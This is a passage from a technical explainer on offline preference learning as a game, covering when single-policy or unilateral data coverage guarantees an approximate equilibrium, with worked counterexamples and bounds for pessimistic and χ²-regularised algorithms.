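The plug-in procedure can do much worse. Both worlds fit the data perfectly, so it may learn world 2 when world 1 is true. If it then always answers b, it loses every comparison with c, and its gap is 2, the largest possible. Pessimism avoids this by judging each policy by the worse of the two worlds. It leads to the compromise above, which still has a gap of 1/3. Using only responses in the data is worse than this compromise, because with p(c) = 0 the gap is at least 1/2 in one of the worlds.

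With scalar rewards, the unseen responses didn't affect the safe response's reward. In a game, always answering a is an equilibrium only if c doesn't beat it, and the data contain no comparison of a with c. Single-policy coverage makes the estimate accurate when both responses come from the equilibrium policy. But the equilibrium policy's average margin against itself is zero by skew symmetry, so this is the one margin of that policy we can know without data.

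The example still works without an exact tie, which is rare, and with a reference policy that gives every response some tiny probability, as a language model does. Let a beat b by a margin of 0.0003 in both worlds, and let the reference policy give c once in 10,000 answers. Always answering a is still an equilibrium in world 1. World 2 now has a cycle, whose equilibrium gives a about a third of the time, b about two-thirds and c about once in 5,000 answers. The largest coverage ratio is still about 2 in each world, but c is absent from a dataset of 1,000 comparisons four times out of five. When c is absent, the data again give no way to tell the worlds apart, so the expected gap is about 0.27 or more in one of them. For any larger dataset, making c rarer and the margin proportionally smaller has the same effect, while the ratio stays near 2.

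### Why Bradley-Terry excludes both worlds

Two responses that tie with each other under the Bradley-Terry model must have the same win rate against c. In both worlds, a and b tie but have different win rates against c, so no choice of rewards produces either world.

With a reward model, the learner also doesn't need the missing comparisons. If a and b have equal rewards and the data cover an equilibrium policy, then c cannot have the highest reward, because the only equilibrium policy would then be always to answer c, which the data do not cover. Every mixture of a and b is therefore an equilibrium, and the learner can pick one without seeing c. In a general preference model, the learner cannot tell from the same coverage which of a and b is safe to pick.

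### The lower bounds for games

The first proofs concerned games with recorded payoffs. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, studied games with several rounds, where the players' moves also determine what situation they face next. Their counterexample has only one round. The first player chooses a row to make the payoff high, and the second chooses a column to make it low.

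| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **a₂** | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The only equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) if the unknown entry is 0 and (a₂, b₂) if it is 1. The dataset contains the other three action pairs equally often, so it covers the equilibrium in both games with a ratio of 3. Every output has a gap of at least 0.25 in one of the games, with payoffs from 0 to 1. Cui and Du note that Zhong and colleagues independently showed in 2022 that single-policy coverage is insufficient in games with a linear structure.

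In each game, this dataset covers the equilibrium and one player's deviation from it. The only missing pair is the one where the other player deviates. This gap led to the condition of unilateral coverage, which requires data on the equilibrium policy against every opponent.

Huang and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't carry over to preferences, because its payoffs are not skew-symmetric. In a preference game, both players choose from the same responses. The missing entry would be the margin of response 2 over response 1, which is minus the margin of response 1 over response 2, and the data contain the latter. No counterexample with two responses is possible if the reference policy samples both responses in each comparison independently, because it would have to produce both responses to cover an equilibrium in each world, and the data would then compare them.

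Huang and colleagues therefore use four responses. The reference policy gives a and b with probability 1/C each, gives c the rest of the time, and never gives d. The first three all tie with one another, and the two worlds differ only in how they fare against d:

| | a beats d | b beats d | c beats d |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World 1** | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| **World 2** | 0% | 50% | 0% |

In world 1, the policy that always answers *a* ties with every alternative. In world 2, the same is true of the policy that always answers *b*. Both policies have coverage coefficient C, which can be as small as 2. Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected gap is at least 1/8 in one of the worlds. This holds even if the learner knows in advance that the truth is one of these two preference models, so the difficulty does not come from a model class that is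 too large or that leaves out the truth.

The constant of 1/8 is conservative. It comes from a general inequality for telling two distributions apart, which loses a factor even when, as here, the distributions are identical. A direct calculation gives 1/2:

- in world 1, the gap is at least 2p(d), because c always beats d;
- in world 1, it is also at least 2(p(b) − p(c)), which is twice the margin of d;
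- in world 2, it is at least 2(p(a) + p(c)), again twice the margin of d.

Adding the first two bounds to twice the third gives 2 + 2p(a), which is at least 2. The sum counts four gaps, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A policy that gives b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each has a gap of exactly 1/2 in both worlds. Its strongest opponent wins 62.5% of the time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the negative result to games in which the learner sees preference labels instead of payoffs. Each label compares two complete plays of the game, including every player's moves, and follows the Bradley-Terry model for one player's total reward. They argue by reduction that anyone who has the payoffs can simulate such labels, so a method that learned an equilibrium from labels with single-policy coverage would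 also work with payoffs under the same coverage, which Cui and Du have ruled out.

They also give a direct counterexample. Two players have two moves each, and the dataset contains only plays in which both choose the first move or both choose the second. Each of those plays is worth 0.5 to the first player, so the labels are coin flips. The data fits both a game in which the first move always wins against the second and a game in which it always loses. Any output has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of the two games. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't help because it constrains the labels, which compare whole plays, and leaves the payoffs of the game unrestricted. For the same reason, this is not a counterexample for preference games, where the comparisons are the payoffs. The corresponding preference dataset would only compare a response with itself.

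### Which guarantee this rules out

Suppose an algorithm's expected gap after n comparisons is at most f(C, n) in every preference game, where C is the coverage coefficient of an equilibrium policy. These results imply that f(2, n) is at least 1/2, however large n is. A better optimiser, a larger preference model or a more pessimistic objective does not change this, because the data are the same in both worlds.

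A guarantee is still possible for a restricted class of games, as the Bradley-Terry case shows, or if it depends on coverage of more than the equilibrium policy. The results also don't imply that a particular dataset with single-policy coverage must fail. If c lost to a in every preference model that fits the data, always answering a would be safe even if the data contained no comparison between them.

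A weaker guarantee is also possible if both players may use only policies with a coefficient of at most C. By the earlier error bound, the plug-in equilibrium of this restricted game has a gap of at most 2εC against opponents who obey the same restriction, where ε is the average error in the margin. In the three-response example, every mixture of a and b has a gap of zero against such opponents. This includes always answering b in world 1, even though c beats b every time there.

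## What is unilateral coverage, and why does it suffice?

In the preference counterexamples, the data are missing a comparison between the response that the equilibrium policy gives and some response that it doesn't give. Unilateral coverage requires the data to include comparisons between every response that the equilibrium policy uses and every other possible response. It doesn't require comparisons between two responses that the policy never gives. The name comes from game theory, where a unilateral deviation is a change of strategy by one player while the other's strategy stays fixed.

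### The definition

Fix a prompt, and let μ(a, b) be the probability that a comparison in the data has a as the first response and b as the second. For an equilibrium policy π*, the unilateral coverage coefficient is

C_uni = the largest value of π*(a) × π(b) / μ(a, b) over all responses a and b and all opponents π.

An opponent may always give the same response, so π(b) can be 1, and the formula reduces to the largest value of π*(a) / μ(a, b). The formula also requires comparisons of a response with itself and counts the two orders of a pair separately. Neither matters in practice, because a response always ties with itself and swapping the order only flips the sign of the margin. With several prompts, the maximum is over prompts as well as responses.

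Cui and Du introduced the condition for their games with several rounds, known as Markov games. In each round, both players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Let d(π₁, π₂) be the probability of a given state and pair of actions in a given round when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂, and let d_data be the same probability in the data. For an equilibrium (π₁*, π₂*), their coefficient is

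C* = the largest value of d(π₁*, π₂) / d_data or d(π₁, π₂*) / d_data,

over all rounds, states, actions and strategies π₁ and π₂. If the game has several equilibria, C* uses the one with the smallest value. A preference game is a Markov game with a single round, in which the state is the prompt. Both players can use the same equilibrium policy, so the two ratios concern the same pairs of responses in opposite orders.

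### What the condition requires in the two worlds

Responses a and b tie in both worlds of the three-response example. In world 1, a beats c 75% of the time and c always beats b, so always answering a is an equilibrium policy. World 2 swaps the roles of a and b. Unilateral coverage requires the following comparisons for these policies.

| | a with b | a with c | b with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World 1** | required | required | not required |
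| **World 2** | required | not required | required |

The original dataset compared only a with b, so it lacks one necessary comparison in each world. In world 1, the result of b against c does not affect whether a is safe, because a ties with b and beats c. World 1 also has equilibrium policies that answer b up to a third of the time, and covering one of those would require comparisons of b with c. The definition of C* allows for this by using the least demanding equilibrium.

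The earlier cycle needs all three pairs because its equilibrium policy uses all three responses. With more responses, unilateral coverage can leave out most of the pairs. If one of 100 responses ties with or beats all the others, the 99 of 4,950 pairs that include it are enough. If the equilibrium policy mixes ten of the 100 responses, the condition requires 945 pairs.

Someone collecting data for world 1 would compare a with c, and someone collecting data for world 2 would compare b with c, but nobody knows in advance which world is real. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) describes this as a circularity problem. The condition is hard to verify because it refers to an equilibrium that the data are supposed to reveal.

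The coefficient can depend heavily on the equilibrium. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games Under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies games such as auctions, where each player knows something the other doesn't. It constructs a game with m private types per player in which the coefficient is 4m. If both players can see everything, the payoffs and the data stay the same but the equilibrium changes, and the coefficient rises to 4m². With other data, letting both players see everything can lower the coefficient instead. If the equilibrium policy is held fixed, the two coefficients are equal even though a better-informed opponent has more options, because each coefficient depends only on the worst single combination of state and actions.

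### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

The plug-in procedure can fail even with unilateral coverage. Suppose world 1 is true and the data contain many comparisons of a with b and of a with c, but none of b with c. The learned model must fill in the missing entry, and it may predict that b always beats c. If it also predicts that b beats a 50.1% of the time, the plug-in equilibrium always answers b. In world 1, c always beats b, so the gap is again 2.

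Ye and colleagues avoid this with pessimism. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit P-hat to the n comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every model in the class whose predictions are close to those of P-hat on the recorded comparisons. The squared differences, added up over all n comparisons, may come to at most log(F/δ), where F is the number of models in the class and δ is the acceptable probability of failure.
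3. For each policy, find its lowest win rate against any opponent under any of the models kept. Output the policy for which this lowest win rate is highest.

The second step has to keep the true model P*, and Ye and colleagues prove that it does with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that P* is in the class. A model that differs from P* on many recorded comparisons usually assigns the recorded winners a lower likelihood than P* does, and the probability that it assigns them a higher one shrinks exponentially with the total squared difference. Making the guarantee hold for a class of F models adds log F to the threshold. With a million models and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 16.8. Over 10,000 comparisons, this lets a model in the set differ from P-hat by a root-mean-square of about 4 percentage points.

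In world 1, suppose the remaining models let a beat b between 47% and 53% of the time and a beat c between 72% and 78% of the time, in any combination. They don't restrict how often b beats c, so always answering b has a worst-case win rate of 0%. Always answering a has a worst case of 47%. The best policy answers a two-thirds of the time and b one-third, with a worst case of 48%. It includes some b in case b is slightly better than a, but limits b's share because c might always beat b. Under the true preferences, this policy is an equilibrium.

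### Why only one term of the loss matters

Let W(π, π′) be the true win rate of π against π′, and let L(π, π′) be its lowest win rate under any model kept. The algorithm's output is π̂. Three opponents appear in the proof:

- σ, which makes L(π*, σ) as low as possible;
- τ, which makes L(π̂, τ) as low as possible;
- ρ, the strongest opponent of π̂ under the true preferences.

The loss is 1/2 − W(π̂, ρ), the amount by which the output's worst true win rate falls below one half. Since W(π*, π*) = 1/2, the loss is the sum of five differences:

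1. W(π*, π*) − W(π*, σ). This is at most zero, because π* wins at least half the time against any opponent.
2. W(π*, σ) − L(π*, σ). This can be positive.
3. L(π*, σ) − L(π̂, τ). This is at most zero, because the algorithm chose π̂ for having the best worst case.
4. L(π̂, τ) − L(π̂, ρ). This is at most zero, because τ is the worst opponent for π̂ under the models kept.
5. L(π̂, ρ) − W(π̂, ρ). This is at most zero, because P* is one of the models kept.

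The middle quantities cancel, so the loss is at most the second difference, which measures how far the worst retained model is from the truth when π* plays σ. The bound contains no error term for the learned policy π̂. The algorithm's estimate of π̂ may be far off, but by construction it can only be too low.

Nobody knows before training which opponent σ will be, so the data have to cover π* against every opponent, a condition called unilateral coverage. Both P* and the worst model are close to P-hat on the recorded comparisons, and the coverage coefficient limits how far each can be from P-hat on comparisons of π* with σ.

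Ye and colleagues' payoff also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalties cancel in the second difference, and the other four steps work the same way with or without them.

### The guarantee

The resulting theorem, which is Theorem 1 in their paper, states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 4β × √(C/n), where β² = 2 log(F/δ).

Without the penalties, the duality gap in margins is four times the loss. To halve the bound, developers need four times as many comparisons, as with an ordinary average. The coefficient C is the largest value, over all opponents π and all models P in the class, of

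(average of P − P-hat when π* plays π)² / (average of (P − P-hat)² over the data distribution).

This coefficient is never larger than C_uni, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and switching from the policies' distribution of pairs to the data's multiplies that average by at most C_uni. It can also be much smaller, because it depends only on errors that some model in the class could make. Suppose every model in the class follows Bradley-Terry with bounded rewards, and the data compare only a with b and b with c. If the equilibrium policy always answers a, then C_uni is infinite, because the data never compare a with c. But C is finite, since two models that nearly agree on the recorded pairs must also nearly agree on a against c.

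Unilateral coverage can require far fewer comparisons than estimating every pair. Suppose one of 100 responses ties with or beats all the others, and the data compare only that response with the other 99. To guarantee that no opponent wins more than 55% of the time, each of these 99 margins must be estimated to within 0.05 of its true value. (Pessimism may subtract another 0.05 from an estimate that is already 0.05 too low, so the best opponent's margin can reach 0.1.) By Hoeffding's inequality, 95% confidence takes about 6,600 comparisons of each pair, or 656,000 in total. Estimating all 4,950 pairs for the same guarantee took 12 million. However, collecting only the 99 pairs requires already knowing which response to compare with the rest.

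The constants in Theorem 1 are much looser. For the same dataset, where C is at most 99, and a class of a million models, the theorem requires about 21 million comparisons. Its scaling is more useful, because the bound depends on the size of the class only through a logarithm and on the number of possible pairs only through C. The bound therefore also applies when there are too many pairs to estimate one by one.

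Searching over every opponent and every plausible model isn't feasible for a language model. Ye and colleagues also analyse a second kind of pessimism, which subtracts a bonus from each estimated win rate, with a larger bonus where models that fit the data could disagree more. This method has a bound with a larger coefficient and needs an uncertainty estimate at every point, but they expect it to be easier to approximate in practice. Their experiments test a method that collects new comparisons during training, so the case for the three-step algorithm is theoretical.

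Other analyses require less than this theorem does. A refined version of the bound adapts to the opponent. Zhang and colleagues show that unilateral coverage is enough without pessimism if there is a penalty for deviating from the reference policy.

### In what sense the condition is necessary

Cui and Du also prove a worst-case converse. They consider a class of games and datasets in which at most one unilateral deviation is missing from the data, and the density ratios for all the others are at most twice the two players' total number of actions. This class includes their two-by-two games with one unknown payoff, so no algorithm can find the equilibrium for every member of the class, however many records it has.

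A preference version needs three responses. Suppose the data compare b and c only with a common baseline a, and show that b ties with a while c always beats a. Two worlds are consistent with these data. In the first, b always beats c, and the equilibrium policy always answers b. In the second, c always beats b, and the equilibrium policy always answers c. In both worlds, the comparison of b with c is the only one missing for unilateral coverage. If an algorithm answers c with probability p, its gap is at least 2p in the first world and at least 2(1 − p) in the second. The gap is therefore at least 1 in one of the two worlds, where some opponent wins at least 75% of the time. With three or more responses, comparing everything with a single baseline gives unilateral coverage only if always giving the baseline is an equilibrium policy.

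Later papers tend to state the converse without its conditions. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) describes unilateral coverage as "necessary and sufficient to provide any meaningful guarantees" in zero-sum games. It is necessary for a guarantee that holds in *every* game, when nothing else limits the possible payoffs. A particular dataset can still suffice without it. If a learner already knows that one of the two worlds in the a, b, c example is true, a few comparisons of a with c show which one. In world 2 the learner can then safely answer b, although the data never compare b with c.

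Cui and Du call the condition minimal because no weaker condition is enough in general, but they note that other minimal conditions may exist that are neither weaker nor stronger than this one.

### How many records a Markov game takes

Cui and Du's algorithm for Markov games is pessimistic on behalf of both players. It lowers each estimated payoff for the player who wants a high payoff and raises it for the player who wants a low one, by an amount proportional to one over the square root of the number of records. Let S be the number of states, A and B the numbers of actions of the two players, and H the number of rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, a refined version of the algorithm has a gap of at most

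√(C* × S × A × B × H³ / n).

The product A × B comes from the number of action pairs. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, replaced it with the sum A + B. They study games without a fixed end, in which each round counts for γ times as much as the one before, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of H. For a gap of ε, their algorithm needs about

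C_clipped × S × (A + B) / ((1 − γ)³ × ε²)

records, again up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm can improve on this in general. With 100 actions per player, A × B is 10,000 and A + B is 200.

The clipped coefficient C_clipped differs from C* only in capping the probability in the numerator at 1/(S(A + B)) before dividing by the probability in the data. C_clipped can therefore be small even when a combination that the players would reach all the time is much less common in the data. For example, suppose there is one prompt with 100 responses, the equilibrium policy always gives one particular response, and the data is spread evenly over the 199 ordered pairs that include this response. Then C* is 199, while C_clipped is just under 1.

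Yan and colleagues estimate every state separately, as do Cui and Du. For preferences, the states are the prompts, so the required number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of prompts. A preference model is supposed to generalise across prompts, and Ye and colleagues' theorem allows for this by replacing the counts of states and actions with the size of the model class. The Markov-game analyses also treat payoffs as fixed numbers, whereas preference labels are noisy. Cui and Du consider the extension to noisy payoffs straightforward, since the harder part of their problem is learning how the states change.

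### The coefficient is at least the number of responses

Yan and colleagues note that C* is never smaller than the larger of A and B. For a prompt with K possible responses, this means C_uni is at least K. By definition, μ(a, b) ≥ π*(a) / C_uni for every a and b. When we sum this inequality over all K² ordered pairs, the left side is 1, because μ is a probability distribution. The right side is K / C_uni, because the probabilities π*(a) sum to 1 for each of the K values of b. So 1 ≥ K / C_uni, and therefore C_uni ≥ K.

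The bound is exact if the first response in each comparison comes from π* and the second is equally likely to be any of the K responses. If we ignore comparisons of a response with itself and count a pair in either order, the bound falls to (K − 1)/2 at best.

This dependence on K is not a problem for multiple-choice questions, but it is prohibitive for free text. Even with only two choices at every token, a 100-token answer makes K about 10³⁰, as large as C_all in the earlier example. The theorem's bound depends on C/n, so no conceivable dataset is large enough for a coefficient of that size. Clipping doesn't help, because it moves the dependence on K from the coefficient into the factor A + B. The only solution is to use a class of models in which what a model learns about some responses constrains its predictions about others. Ye and colleagues' coefficient can then be far below K, but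 the theorem doesn't establish whether it is that small for a large neural network.

### When both responses come from the same policy

The main attraction of unilateral coverage is that it leaves out comparisons between responses the equilibrium policy never gives. In a common way of building preference datasets, this exemption is worth very little. Developers sample both responses independently from one reference policy πref, so μ(a, b) = πref(a) × πref(b), and the coefficient splits into two factors:

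C_uni = (largest value of π*(a) / πref(a)) × (largest value of 1 / πref(b)).

The second factor is C_all, the coefficient for covering every policy. The first factor is at least 1, because two probability distributions over the same responses can't have a ratio below 1 everywhere, and it is at most C_all. So, as Gao and colleagues point out in an appendix to *REBEL*,

C_all ≤ C_uni ≤ C_all².

In the earlier cycle, with the same reference policy as before, the factors are 5 and 10, so C_uni is 50.

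If C_uni is finite, the reference policy therefore gives every response with probability at least 1/C_uni. Every pair eventually appears in the data, including the pairs that unilateral coverage was supposed to make unnecessary. In world 1, for example, the data must compare a with c, but a reference policy that sometimes answers b and sometimes answers c will also produce comparisons of b with c. So under independent sampling, a dataset that covers the equilibrium policy against all opponents also covers every other policy.

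Gao and colleagues call the two coefficients equivalent on these grounds and state their own guarantee for general preferences in terms of C_all. Calling them equivalent is fair when asking whether coverage is finite, but less so when asking how much data to collect, since coefficients of 100 and 10,000 require very different numbers of comparisons. Gao and colleagues conjecture that general preferences require stronger coverage than rewards do, and they leave the question of how much is necessary to future work.

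The exemption helps more when the two responses in a comparison come from different sources. Suppose there are 100 responses and one is the best. If both responses in each comparison are drawn uniformly at random, C_uni is 10,000. If one is always the best response and the other is drawn uniformly at random, C_uni falls to 100, its lowest possible value.

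## When can weaker coverage be enough?

Unilateral coverage is necessary for a method that has to work in every game, but a particular game may be easier. Some opponents are so weak that a rough estimate of their win rate is enough. If the strongest opponents use only responses that are common in the data, the learner can ignore the rest. If preferences have a simple structure, the recorded comparisons may determine the results of others that nobody made. Each of these conditions leads to a guarantee under weaker coverage. These guarantees are consistent with the impossibility results because the counterexamples violate their assumptions.

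### Covering only the dangerous opponents

The bounds for unilateral coverage depend on whichever opponent the data cover worst, even if that opponent is harmless. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, prove a bound that takes the opponent's strength into account. Their algorithm works for any number of players:

1. For each policy, keep every payoff estimate that fits the data.
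2. Evaluate each possible deviation optimistically, by the highest of its estimates, and the policy itself pessimistically, by the lowest.
3. The largest difference between the two is an upper limit on what any player could gain by deviating. Output the policy with the smallest upper limit.

In a preference game, this amounts to picking the policy with the best worst-case win rate, because a high estimate of the opponent's win rate implies a low estimate of the policy's. The algorithm of Ye and colleagues picks its policy this way.

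The paper illustrates the gain with a one-round, two-player game. The row player wants a high payoff and the column player wants a low one (the paper's text swaps these roles by mistake).

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **a₂** | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| **a₃** | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). Suppose it makes up a share p₁ of the records, and each of the four deviations from it, such as (a₁, b₂), makes up a much smaller share p₂. The bound based on unilateral coverage requires about 1/(p₂ε²) records for a gap of ε, because it calls for estimating every deviation's payoff to within ε. But each deviation lowers the payoff of the player who makes it by 0.25, so once there are enough records to rule a deviation out, a more precise estimate of its payoff is unnecessary. The new bound requires only about 1/p₂ or 1/(p₁ε²) records, whichever is larger.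 With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 records instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The same saving is possible with preferences. In an earlier example, one of 100 responses tied with or beat all the others, and it took 656,000 comparisons to guarantee that no opponent would win more than 55% of the time. Suppose instead that this response beats each of the others at least 70% of the time, a margin of at least 0.4. Estimating each margin to within 0.2 is then enough to show that none of the others beats it. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 410 comparisons per pair, or 41,000 in total. The pessimistic algorithm then outputs exactly the best response, and the gap is zero. The more often an opponent loses to the best response, the less accurately its margin needs to be estimated.

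Ye and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind for their own pessimistic algorithm. As before, W is a true win rate, L is the lowest win rate that still fits the data, σ is the opponent for which L(π*, σ) is lowest, and the loss is how far the output's worst true win rate falls below one half. Leaving out the penalties for moving away from the reference policy, the refined argument takes three steps:

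- The output's worst-case win rate is at least L(π*, σ), so the loss is at most 1/2 − L(π*, σ).
- The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any π′, so 1/2 is at most W(π*, π′).
- The loss is therefore at most [W(π*, π′) − L(π*, π′)] + [L(π*, π′) − L(π*, σ)].

The first bracket is the estimation error for π′, which Ye and colleagues bound by 4√(2 log(F/δ) × C(π′)/n). As before, F is the number of candidate models, δ the acceptable probability of failure and n the number of comparisons. The coefficient C(π′) measures how well the data cover π* against π′ alone. The second bracket measures how far π′ is from being the most threatening opponent. The inequality holds for every π′, so the loss is at most the smallest bound that any π′ gives.

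Suppose the equilibrium policy always answers a, and the data contain many comparisons of a with b but few of a with c. The true win rate of a is 50% against b and 60% against c, while the lowest rates that still fit the data are 45% and 42%. The earlier bound uses c, the worst case, and gives 60 − 42 = 18 percentage points. The refined bound uses b instead and gives (50 − 45) + (45 − 42) = 8 points. Poor coverage of c adds only 3 points to this bound, because the lowest rate against c is just 3 points below the lowest rate against b, which the data cover well.

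This doesn't help if an opponent missing from the data could be far stronger than any in the data. In the three-response counterexample, the data contain no comparisons of a with c, so L(a, c) is zero. Even if the estimate for b is accurate to within 3 points, the refined bound is 3 + 47 = 50 points, the largest possible loss.

Nobody has to identify the dangerous opponents in advance, because the bound adapts to them without any change to the algorithm. The bound is little help in planning data collection, though, because L depends on labels that don't exist yet.

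The pessimistic algorithm is easy to run for a short list of responses. If each pair has its own confidence interval, the algorithm solves the same linear program as for the plug-in equilibrium, but with each estimated margin replaced by the lower end of its interval. It remains infeasible for a language model's full range of answers. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as information-theoretic, meaning the results concern what can be learned from the data, not how long the computation takes.

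### Keeping the learned policy near the data

If both players may use only well-covered policies, the plug-in equilibrium has a small gap against opponents who follow the same restriction, but real opponents need not follow it. Huang and colleagues replace the restriction with a penalty on the learned policy and bound how much an opponent could gain from responses that the data cover poorly.

Their penalty is based on the χ²-divergence, which for a policy π is (C(π) − 1)/2, where C(π) is the averaged coverage coefficient. The divergence is zero for the reference policy and 4.5 for a policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives a tenth of the time.

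The method, iterative χPO, extends their reward-based method χPO to general preferences through self-play:

1. Fit the margins to the n comparisons by least squares.
2. Sample another m pairs of responses from the reference policy. These need no labels.
3. Start with the reference policy. In each of T rounds, sample an opposing response from the current policy and score every response by its estimated margin over that one.
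4. Choose the next policy to have a high average score, minus β times its divergence from the reference policy, minus a further penalty for moving far from the current policy. (The divergence here is the χ²-divergence plus a milder term.) In practice, this step is a regression on the m unlabelled pairs.
5. Output an equal mixture of the policies from all T rounds.

The penalty stops the policy from giving any response more than roughly 1 + 1/β times as often as the reference policy does.

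The guarantee depends on how much stronger an opponent could become by leaving the data. Let S(C) be the best margin that any policy achieves against the learned policy π̂, minus the best margin achieved by a policy whose divergence is at most C on every prompt. Let N be the number of policies in the class that the method searches, and let V be a limit on the values that its regressions can produce. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

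Gap(π̂) ≤ S(C) + C × [V log(N/δ)/√m + log(N × F/δ)/√n] for every C ≥ 1.

The algorithm doesn't use C, so we can take the bound at whichever value of C makes it smallest. Suppose the strongest opponent of π̂ always gives a response that appears once in 1,000 reference answers, and wins by a margin of 0.12. Another response makes up half the reference answers and wins by 0.10. If the term in square brackets is 0.001, a C of 1 gives a bound of 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.021, where 0.02 is the difference between the two margins. Including the rare response would require a C of about 500, and the bound would be about 0.5.

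**The data must therefore cover some near-best response to the learned policy π̂.** The bound doesn't require them to cover π̂ itself because, as with scalar rewards, the penalty outgrows the error. The penalty doesn't apply to the opponent, so the opponent's coverage remains in the bound. π̂ isn't known before training, so a guarantee made then would need the condition to hold for every policy the method might output.

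This condition is much more plausible for free text than unilateral coverage, which requires the data to cover every possible answer. An opponent that samples from the reference policy and keeps only answers among the best 5% against π̂ has a coefficient of 1/0.05 = 20 and a divergence of 9.5, however many possible answers there are. If no single answer does much better than this opponent, S(9.5) is small. So a good answer that is rare only because of its exact wording does no harm if the reference policy often gives equally good answers in other words.

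The condition fails in the three-response counterexample. Responses a and b tie, and the policy can't move to c because the reference policy never gives it, so the policy stays at half a and half b. In both worlds, c beats that mixture by a margin of 0.25, while no mixture of a and b beats it. S(C) is therefore 0.25 for every C, and no amount of data can make the bound smaller.

Huang and colleagues say that if every policy has a divergence of at most C, about C/ε² comparisons are enough for a gap of ε. But their bound implies C²/ε², because C/√n is below ε only when n is greater than C²/ε². A simple case confirms that the square is needed. With 100 equally likely responses, every policy has a divergence of at most 49.5. For a gap of 0.1, the two formulas give about 5,000 and 245,000 comparisons, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Suppose that two responses beat all the others, and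 that one of the two beats the other 60% of the time, but nobody knows which. Those two would be compared with each other about once in 5,000 comparisons, which isn't enough to tell which is better, and about 49 times in 245,000, which usually is.

The theorem also assumes that the class of preference models contains the true one, and that the class of policies contains the exact solution to every round's problem. But each step is ordinary supervised learning, with no search over all the models that fit the data. In that sense, iterative χPO is much closer to something developers could run than the pessimistic algorithms are.

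The number of rounds is a problem, though. The theorem sets the number of rounds to T = mn/(nV² + m), and β to 1/√T. With 10,000 comparisons, a million unlabelled pairs and V = 2, the smallest value the theorem allows, T is about 9,600. Each round requires training the language model again, and the output is a mixture of all the resulting policies. A developer might reasonably stop after a few rounds, but the theorem wouldn't cover the result. Huang and colleagues' experiments don't show how well stopping early would work, because they test only the reward-based method.

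### Letting some comparisons determine others

The third way to weaken the coverage requirement is to count only the errors that some candidate model could make. Density ratios treat every pair as a separate unknown, even though a preference model's parameters affect many pairs at once.

For a distribution ν over pairs whose accuracy matters, the coverage coefficient relative to a model class is

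C_class(ν) = the largest value of (average squared error of M under ν) / (average squared error of M under the data distribution),

over all models M in the class. Zhang and colleagues define such a ratio for games with many rounds, and this is what it becomes when there is only one. It is never larger than the density ratio, and it equals the density ratio if the class contains every possible model, because one of those models has all its error on the worst-covered pair. The coefficient in Ye and colleagues' theorems is a variant of this one.

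Ye and colleagues apply the idea to a Bradley-Terry model in which a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features. They show that the uncertainty about a pair depends on the difference between the two responses' features and on how much the recorded comparisons vary in that direction. If that difference is a linear combination of feature differences in the data, the data determine the result even if nobody has compared the pair.

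Suppose response a is a plain answer, b adds an example, c adds a source, and d adds both. In the assumed class, the example adds θ₁ to the reward and the source adds θ₂, so d's reward is θ₁ + θ₂ higher than a's. The data contain only comparisons of a with b and a with c, in equal numbers. If b beats a 70% of the time, then θ₁ = log(7/3), and if c beats a 60% of the time, then θ₂ = log(3/2). The odds of d beating a are therefore 7/3 × 3/2 = 3.5, which is a win rate of 78%. The same method gives the win rates for the other pairs.

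| | In the data? | If the effects add up | If they clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b beats a** | yes | 70% | 70% |
| **c beats a** | yes | 60% | 60% |
| **b beats c** | no | 61% | 61% |
| **d beats a** | no | 78% | 37% |
| **d beats b** | no | 60% | 20% |
| **d beats c** | no | 70% | 28% |

If the effects are additive, the equilibrium policy always answers d, which appears in no comparison, so every density ratio for it is infinite. A Bradley-Terry model without the features wouldn't help, because d could have any reward. But with the features and 2,000 comparisons of each recorded pair, the predicted win rate of d over a has a standard error of only 1.2 percentage points.

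The coefficient is also easy to calculate. Let u₁ and u₂ be the errors in θ₁ and θ₂. The average squared error in the log-odds over the data is (u₁² + u₂²)/2, and the squared error for d against a is (u₁ + u₂)². The ratio of the second to the first is largest when u₁ = u₂, where it is 4. For d against b or c, the ratio is at most 2. The data therefore cover the equilibrium policy against every single response with a coefficient of 4 on the log-odds scale. Converting to win probabilities raises the coefficient, because the same change in log-odds changes the win probability less when one side nearly always wins. If θ₁ and θ₂ both lie between −2 and 2, the coefficient is at most 23.

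A linear structure can allow cycles. Suppose that each response has d known features, and that each margin M(a, b) is a weighted sum of the products of a feature of a and a feature of b. Skew symmetry requires the margin to change sign when a and b are swapped, which it does if the weights change sign when the two features are swapped. This leaves d(d − 1)/2 free weights. With three features there are three free weights, so the margins of three well-chosen pairs can determine all 4,950 margins among 100 responses, including any cycles.

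This approach needs no new algorithm, because fitting the model already does the inference. Developers rely on it whenever they train a Bradley-Terry reward model. But nobody knows how to calculate the largest ratio over all the functions a neural network could represent. If the network is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, this ratio is no improvement on the density ratio.

### When the assumed structure is false

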